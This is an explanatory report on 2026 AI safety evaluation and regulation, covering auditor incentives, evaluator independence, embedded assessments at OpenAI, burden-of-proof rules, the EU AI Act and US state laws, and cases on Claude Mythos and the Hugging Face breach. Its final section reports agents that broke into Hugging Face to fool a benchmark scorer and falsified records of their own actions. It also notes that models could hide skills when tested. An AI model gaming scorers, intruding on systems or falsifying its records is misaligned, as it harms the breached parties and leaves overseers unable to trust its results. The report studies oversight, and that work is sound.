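- Independent engineers made back-checks, which means that they returned to some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same audit firms often worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't due to better firms.

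Average plant emissions in the second group also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Plants apparently saw less reason to control their pollution when they could count on a clean report anyway.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, since the plants got them as a package. The same rules may also achieve less for AI than they did in Gujarat. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a standard instrument, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. But two competent teams could get very different scores from the same model because one was better at elicitation, so a conflicting back-check wouldn't prove dishonesty. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, so an honest report had consequences.

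Still, back-checks seem worth copying, and they don't have to be common if the penalty is large. If a false pass would bring an evaluator $100,000 in future business, and exposure by a back-check would cost it $500,000, it has no financial reason to cheat once the chance of exposure is above 20%. Random assignment is harder to copy when only a few organisations can do the work.

### Where do AI evaluators get their money?

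On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for them. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this conflict in either company's press release. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and other services, and want audit firms not to depend heavily on any one client. In financial auditing, a common warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Anthropic says that it is paying directly because the work is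 urgent, and that the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments.

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, so it doesn't lose income when it publishes something OpenAI dislikes, though its donors may have interests too. CNBC reports that METR refused payment for the Hugging Face review and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

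It could lose access, however. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the assessments of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships with those companies, while the assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, did not involve their makers. An evaluator could still test DeepSeek's models after offending the company, but if it offends OpenAI, it may not see the next model until its public release.

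Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that would otherwise get no access will probably accept a narrow scope or a short deadline.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face review.

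Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

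OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says that an investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company didn't say what the breach was, and said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

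Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI's silence about the details isn't strong evidence against it, because employers often have legal reasons to keep them private. Both accounts could also be partly true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have told it something he wasn't allowed to share.

The effect on evaluators depends mostly on what the remaining employees believe. Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, although he is hardly a neutral witness. If ten employees know about an unreported test and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. Fear would have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

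### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can see and publish

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR as one of four organisations that will work inside the company.

| Assessor | Main task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
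| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's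 team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This gap is serious because outsiders can test a public model, but they have almost no way to check a company's conduct unless they are embedded in it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the US digital rights group CDT, warns that badly designed assessments may protect AI companies more than people. A favourable report on one training run could have that effect if OpenAI or its customers treated it as a verdict on the company.

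Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a few models, including at least one internal model. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training and tests. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

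This is a lot of control, but two of the terms limit the damage. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and say whether redactions affected its conclusions. In Dye's model, developers could hide bad results because nobody knew whether the results existed. A published list of refusals removes much of that uncertainty. Apollo can similarly disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, and OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion whenever a company refuses access without adequate justification.

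These terms are better than those evaluators used to accept. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think of that work as an audit.

The rule about internal models is harder to defend. If Hobbhahn is right that models can now cause harm before public release, Transluce may learn most from the models it can't write about. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them. A regulator will see them only if the committee or the law provides for it.

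### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and each additional person with access to weights or source code increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators often work with several competitors, so they may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Export controls can bar a company from showing some material to foreign nationals, and privacy law restricts access to some data. A company's message archive also contains a lot of information about staff and customers that is unrelated to safety.

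OpenAI adds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A company might reasonably start small the first time it tries something, and a successful six-week pilot could make a longer one easier to agree on. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

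Most of these reasons justify controls on how evaluators handle secrets. Companies considering a merger already let selected outsiders examine confidential files in isolated environments, and an AI developer can supply monitored computers and make evaluators liable for leaks. These reasons are weaker grounds for stopping an evaluator from publishing its conclusion. Transluce could report that an internal model deceived its testers without revealing how OpenAI trained it, although the report might still reveal a product that competitors don't know about.

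Someone also has to decide which restrictions are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about them quickly. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Foundation's committee. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but it belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

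### Can a regulator grade independence?

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the EU's AI Office wants to score evaluators on both their qualifications and their independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant danger, know how to run evaluations, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office held a workshop in July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations and published a report on it in October. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested changes to how it would score financial and managerial independence. The Office says its views may still change.

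An evaluator can be independent in one way and not in another, so a score is more suitable than a label of "independent". Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and controls what they see. Accenture's team is supposed to have employee-like access at Anthropic, but Anthropic pays for the team and does other business with Accenture. If the Office combined everything into one total, the two might receive similar scores. Separate scores would tell a regulator more, since it should worry about what Transluce couldn't examine and how Accenture chose to describe its findings.

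## How should rules treat a claim that nobody has verified?

A regulator has to allow or stop a model's release even when no evaluator it trusts has tested the model. A law can decide this in advance by setting a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive, and therefore largely determines who looks for evidence.

### Who has a reason to look for evidence?

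Suppose the developer in the running example doesn't know whether its model can help a novice complete a cyberattack, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it can't. A release is worth 1 to the developer. A trial with novices would cost 0.1 and settle the question, and the regulator would see the result.

If the law allows a release unless the regulator can show harm, and the regulator has no evidence of its own, the developer gets 1 without running the trial and would get 0.5 on average by running it, so it doesn't run it. If the law requires proof of safety instead, the developer gets 0 without the trial and still gets 0.5 on average with it, so it runs the trial.

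If a developer must prove that a product is safe before releasing it, the regulator can stay silent. An official who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful product can wait, and has little reason to publish a government test that supports the developer. A deadline would force the official to act, but if the product can be released when the deadline passes without a decision, the burden of proof shifts back to the regulator.

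The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this problem in a proposed US federal framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government testing body, before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the number of models evaluated before release would depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a team needs 20 working days per model. One team could evaluate about 12 of the 30 models a year, and the other 18 would be released without a finished evaluation. A developer could make this more likely by releasing more versions.

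Which default does less damage depends on how likely models are to be dangerous and how easily each side can prove its case. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is safe, $B$ the benefit of releasing a safe one and $L$ the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Let $d$ be the chance that the regulator can prove a dangerous model dangerous, and $s$ the chance that a developer can prove a safe model safe. The average cost of mistakes is then

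$$(1-p)(1-d)L \quad \text{if release is the default}$$

$$p(1-s)B \quad \text{if release needs proof of safety}$$

In the earlier example, the model has a 60% chance of being safe and the harm is four times the benefit $B$. If each side can prove its case half the time, allowing releases by default has an expected loss of $0.8B$, while requiring proof of safety has an expected loss of $0.3B$. If 95% of models are safe, the expected losses are $0.1B$ and $0.475B$, so the regulator should have to prove that a model is unsafe. This supports putting heavier duties on the most capable models and leaving ordinary ones alone.

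Developers may find it very hard to prove safety, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something. If $s$ is zero, a requirement to prove safety is a ban. In the first case, the ban forgoes $0.6B$, which is less than the loss from releasing models by default. In the second, it forgoes $0.95B$, nearly the whole benefit of the technology. A law that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore has to define how much evidence is enough.

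A rule must also deal fairly with a developer that has no evidence to show. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) studies a judge who can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something. In its model, parties with no evidence may hire an expensive lawyer to signal that they have none, which gives them "the right to be silent without prejudice". Parties with very bad evidence also hire lawyers, and often withhold it. But parties with moderately bad evidence, who would have kept quiet if advice were free, disclose it instead of paying. Raising the cost of advice therefore improves the judge's information. An AI developer could do something similar by paying an auditor to search its records and confirm that it never ran a novice trial. That should work better than hiring a lawyer, because the auditor can check whether the evidence exists.

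### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to define what developers have to show. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which step. The qualifiers "acceptably" and "in a given context" make the task possible, because the developer does not have to prove that harm could never happen.

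In the running example, the developer might argue that its model lacks the skill to help a novice, that its safeguards would stop a novice from using the skill even if the model had it, and that its monitoring would catch anyone who got past the safeguards. If these three claims are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are false is 2.7%.

But each claim may depend on several steps that all have to be right. If the capability claim needs five steps and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only 77% sure of the claim, which is below the 80% that the regulator in the earlier example required. The three lines of defence may also fail together. A model that recognises tests could hide its skill and behave well under simulated monitoring, so neither result would be strong evidence.

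In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this approach to training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats these as a goal rather than a requirement, calling them an "aspirational north star" and admitting that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

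According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposal requires someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If staff don't acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically, whereas a run would usually continue until someone stopped it.

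The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. By November the company had a wider process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

OpenAI carries the burden of proof and also decides whether it has met it. In August, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it validated its safeguards on smaller ones. Accepting this delay suggests that the company took the requirement seriously. But no outsider could have stopped the run if OpenAI had thought weaker evidence was enough. The executives who hold the internal vetoes also want the next model, though a committee of the company's foundation oversees such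 decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the guidelines would be sufficient but thinks they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

### Can demands for evidence become an excuse for delay?

Many people argue that governments should wait for good evidence of AI risks before they impose rules, because premature rules could stifle innovation and delay AI's benefits. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) objects mainly that the companies facing regulation do much of the safety research and have become less open about it since 2020. If developers can avoid rules as long as nobody has proof of harm, they have little reason to look for proof or share it, which is the problem in the novice trial extended from one developer to a whole industry.

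Hiscott compares this with tobacco companies, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because drug regulators keep drugs off the market by demanding proof from the companies that want approval. The tobacco industry demanded proof from people who wanted to restrict it. A demand for proof delays whichever change the law makes conditional on that proof.

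The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, as Hiscott admits, because some AI leaders loudly warn about their own products. Hiscott suggests they may do so to persuade governments to rely on them for advice.

Rules can also make things worse if governments write them without knowing how companies will respond. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that builds a general model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, both of which can spend money on safety. They find that a weak safety rule for the second company alone can make the final product less safe.

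A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose customers pay more for safer products, so the developer and a second company each earn 0.5 for every unit of safety in the final product. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, both add 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. A regulator that doesn't know this then requires the second company to sell products with safety of at least 0.4. The developer realises that the second company will have to reach 0.4 whatever the developer does, so it stops spending on safety.

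| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer at least 0.3, final product at least 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the last row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each wanted the other to spend more on safety, and the rule forces both to. The result is theoretical and depends on customers paying for safety, which they may not do when the victims of an attack are other people. But it shows that a regulator can do harm by setting a standard without finding out what companies already do.

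Hiscott would start with rules that produce evidence. Governments could fund independent research institutes and require developers to register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor what happens after release. Hiscott calls these process rules and contrasts them with substantive rules, which limit what companies can make. In food regulation, for example, a labelling requirement is a process rule, while a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule.

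Process rules are easier to defend when the evidence is poor, because they impose less of a burden if the danger turns out to be small. But a process rule can have the same effect as a ban. For example, "No release until an approved evaluator has finished its tests" stops the release if no approved evaluator has time. A required test may also be a bad one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A law that names a particular benchmark could keep developers running it for years after it has stopped being informative.

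### How often must a regulator check?

Some developers who are legally required to report may lie, and checking every report is expensive. Robert Townsend studied a similar problem in finance in his 1979 paper "Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification". A borrower knows how much a project earned, but an investor has to pay to find out. If the investor must decide in advance exactly which reports to check, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and the investor inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

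This suggests that regulators should audit claims that would benefit the developer, such as a claim that its model is safe enough to release without safeguards. A developer that reports a dangerous capability and accepts restrictions has little reason to lie, so regulators can usually check its report later.

Townsend also pointed out that random checks can be cheaper than fixed ones. Suppose a false report is worth 5% of a developer's annual turnover. If the regulator detects it, the developer loses that gain and pays a fine of 3% of turnover. With a probability of detection $q$, lying brings an average gain of

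$$(1-q)\times 5\% - q\times 3\%$$

This is zero when $q=5/8$, so the regulator has to detect at least 62.5% of false reports. If an audit always catches a false report, auditing 62.5% of reports at random is enough. The regulator has to keep auditing at that rate even when nobody seems to be lying, although a budget office may well see those audits as wasted money.

Audits do miss things, however, and the less they catch, the more of them the regulator needs:

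| False reports an audit catches | Reports to audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 62.5% | 100% |
| 50% | Not enough even at 100% |

If audits catch only half of false reports, a developer that knows it will face an audit still gains 1% of turnover on average by lying. To remove that gain, the regulator would need a fine of 5% of turnover, or better audits. If audits caught only a quarter of false reports, the fine would have to be 15%. Catching half may be optimistic, since audits at the two lower assurance levels are unlikely to find fraud.

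The calculation also assumes that the developer loses its gain when it is caught. If it can keep selling the model after the regulator exposes the lie, a 3% fine doesn't deter it even when detection is certain, because it has still gained 5%. The power to withdraw a model can therefore matter more than the size of the fine. Developers may also be honest to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits, so real companies probably lie less than the calculation suggests.

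### What do current rules require?

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of the rules discussed here. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep documentation. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that affects the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

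Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access, or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

The word "incomplete" matters because it covers the kind of silence that benefits the silent party in Dye's model. If the Commission asks for every novice trial and the developer leaves one out, the omission is an offence. But someone still has to ask the right question, and this part of Article 101 doesn't cover a misleading press release.

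California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It covers catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one, and a system card can serve as this report. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

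- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- include the results of their risk assessments in release reports, and state how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, which had dropped a requirement to publish the assessments. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They generally have to describe what they removed and why.

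SB 53 makes it illegal to publish a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to PolicyRisk. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception protects developers that make honest mistakes, but it also helps a developer that underestimates its model because it never tried hard to elicit the model's skills.

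A $1 million fine is 0.005% of turnover for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. A false report worth 5% of turnover would bring it $1 billion. Even if the developer lost that gain whenever the state caught it, the state would have to catch 99.9% of such lies to deter them through the fine alone. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine outside checks. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits, which the final law left out.

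California has since begun to organise the market for such audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Assembly, in an analysis written before SB 813's final amendments, described these organisations as auditors that a state agency designates for their expertise. As CIO Dive describes them, the laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to buy an audit.

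New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. SB 53 normally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

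The White House accord of September 2026 calls for more outside checking than SB 53 does, but it is voluntary. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no penalty for a company that misleads its auditor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.

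| Rule | What developers must produce | Who checks it | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, and information or model access on request | The Commission or experts it appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Public reports and frameworks, confidential summaries on internal use | No routine outside check | $1 million per violation |
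| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evidence for an audit, if one takes place | Designated verification organisations, registered auditors | SB 53's penalties still apply to the developer's own statements on catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Public frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Internal controls and evidence for an auditor | An external auditor | None |

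These rules generally don't make a developer wait for a regulator to accept its evidence before releasing a model. The EU comes closest to placing the burden of proof on developers, since they have to assess the risks before release and the Commission can have a model withdrawn later.

### Proposals for a US federal law

Congress could change this in 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want an AI bill, would take control of both chambers in January.

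Two proposals from Anthropic, made six weeks apart, place the burden of proof differently. The first is a draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of casualties or damage above SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

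This would leave the burden of proof on the government, and the word "imminent" would make it hard to meet. If officials in the earlier calculation could meet that standard for only one dangerous model in ten, and a model had a 60% chance of being safe, allowing releases by default would lead to an average loss of $1.44B$, compared with $0.6B$ for a complete ban. The registered evaluators would help only if they could show that the danger was imminent as well as real.

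Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further. InfoCom reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, with tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its developer couldn't show a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block training or deployment, even if nobody had proved that harm was imminent. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused while following the rules, so they would still have reason to test more than the law required.

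He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a more capable new model to improve future ones. A fixed wait works even if neither side has any evidence yet, because it gives evaluators time to collect some. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. That gives evaluators about ten working days, half of what independent evaluations often need according to the AEF-1 standard. A 60-day wait would give them around 40.

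Some critics want a default that no evidence could overturn. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Developers would then have no reason to prove that such a system was safe but a strong reason to argue that their latest model wasn't superintelligent, and regulators would still need a way to check that claim.

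## When independent evidence arrived, did the dispute end?

Outsiders examined several of the most contested claims of 2026, though few rules required this. They usually settled a question, but often a narrower one than people had been arguing about.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to let them secure their own software first.

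Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the objections. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Other critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

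The first substantial outside evidence came within days. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

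Three complete runs prove that Mythos can complete the simulated attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems without human help once it had been given network access. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

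People on both sides found support in this, but they were answering different questions. Willison (2026), referring to the model's skill, wrote that the test backed up Anthropic's claims. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, was writing about the threat to organisations with decent security, and said the question was still open.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's other simulation, an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". Epoch AI's account suggests a less dramatic explanation. It distinguishes an early version of Mythos from a much stronger one, which Glasswing partners received on 7 April, and attributes the industrial result to the stronger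 one. If this is right, AISI's first report probably understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure the improvement on the company network. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, there would be a 37% chance of a split at least as uneven as three and six.

Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some people tested the early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. The index isn't fully independent, since it includes results that developers reported themselves, and one of the tests behind the jump is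 Anthropic's own. But newer tests from other groups support the same conclusion, and the evidence on exploiting known flaws went against the sceptics.

It is less clear that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage here may be fewer false alarms, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also check that it is real. Running Mythos and an older model on the same code with the same budget would be the obvious test.

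According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, but nobody could yet say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI admitted the basic facts, so they were never in much dispute, but it was slow to discover them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

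People still wanted to know why the agents did it, whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner and whether it could happen again. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher published a separate 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The two accounts agree on a lot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to it. Both accounts also connect the cheating to tasks that were extremely hard or impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Consistent with this, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the hardest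 22%, according to a figure from OpenAI's report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The outsiders corrected the popular explanation of the motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the test, as many news stories had said. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting them. This is worse for regulators than theft, because agents that try to fool a scorer are attacking the evidence that evaluators depend on. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although the investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique.

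The quality of this evidence depended heavily on access, which OpenAI extended as the work went on. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators returned twice and received nearly 1,200 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a much simpler search, some of which overlapped with the first set. They significantly revised their report after each return visit.

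They also checked whether OpenAI had left out important agents. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied the messages too, but hiding an agent would have meant removing it from both the messages and the transcripts.

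The investigators had to take other things on trust. They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, even though Sol was the other model in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation includes running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour and searching the training data for earlier cases. The investigators did none of these, though they had transcripts with complete reasoning and talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

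The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded how training had produced that behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it removed some detail about how it had trained the main model. The investigators say they left out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

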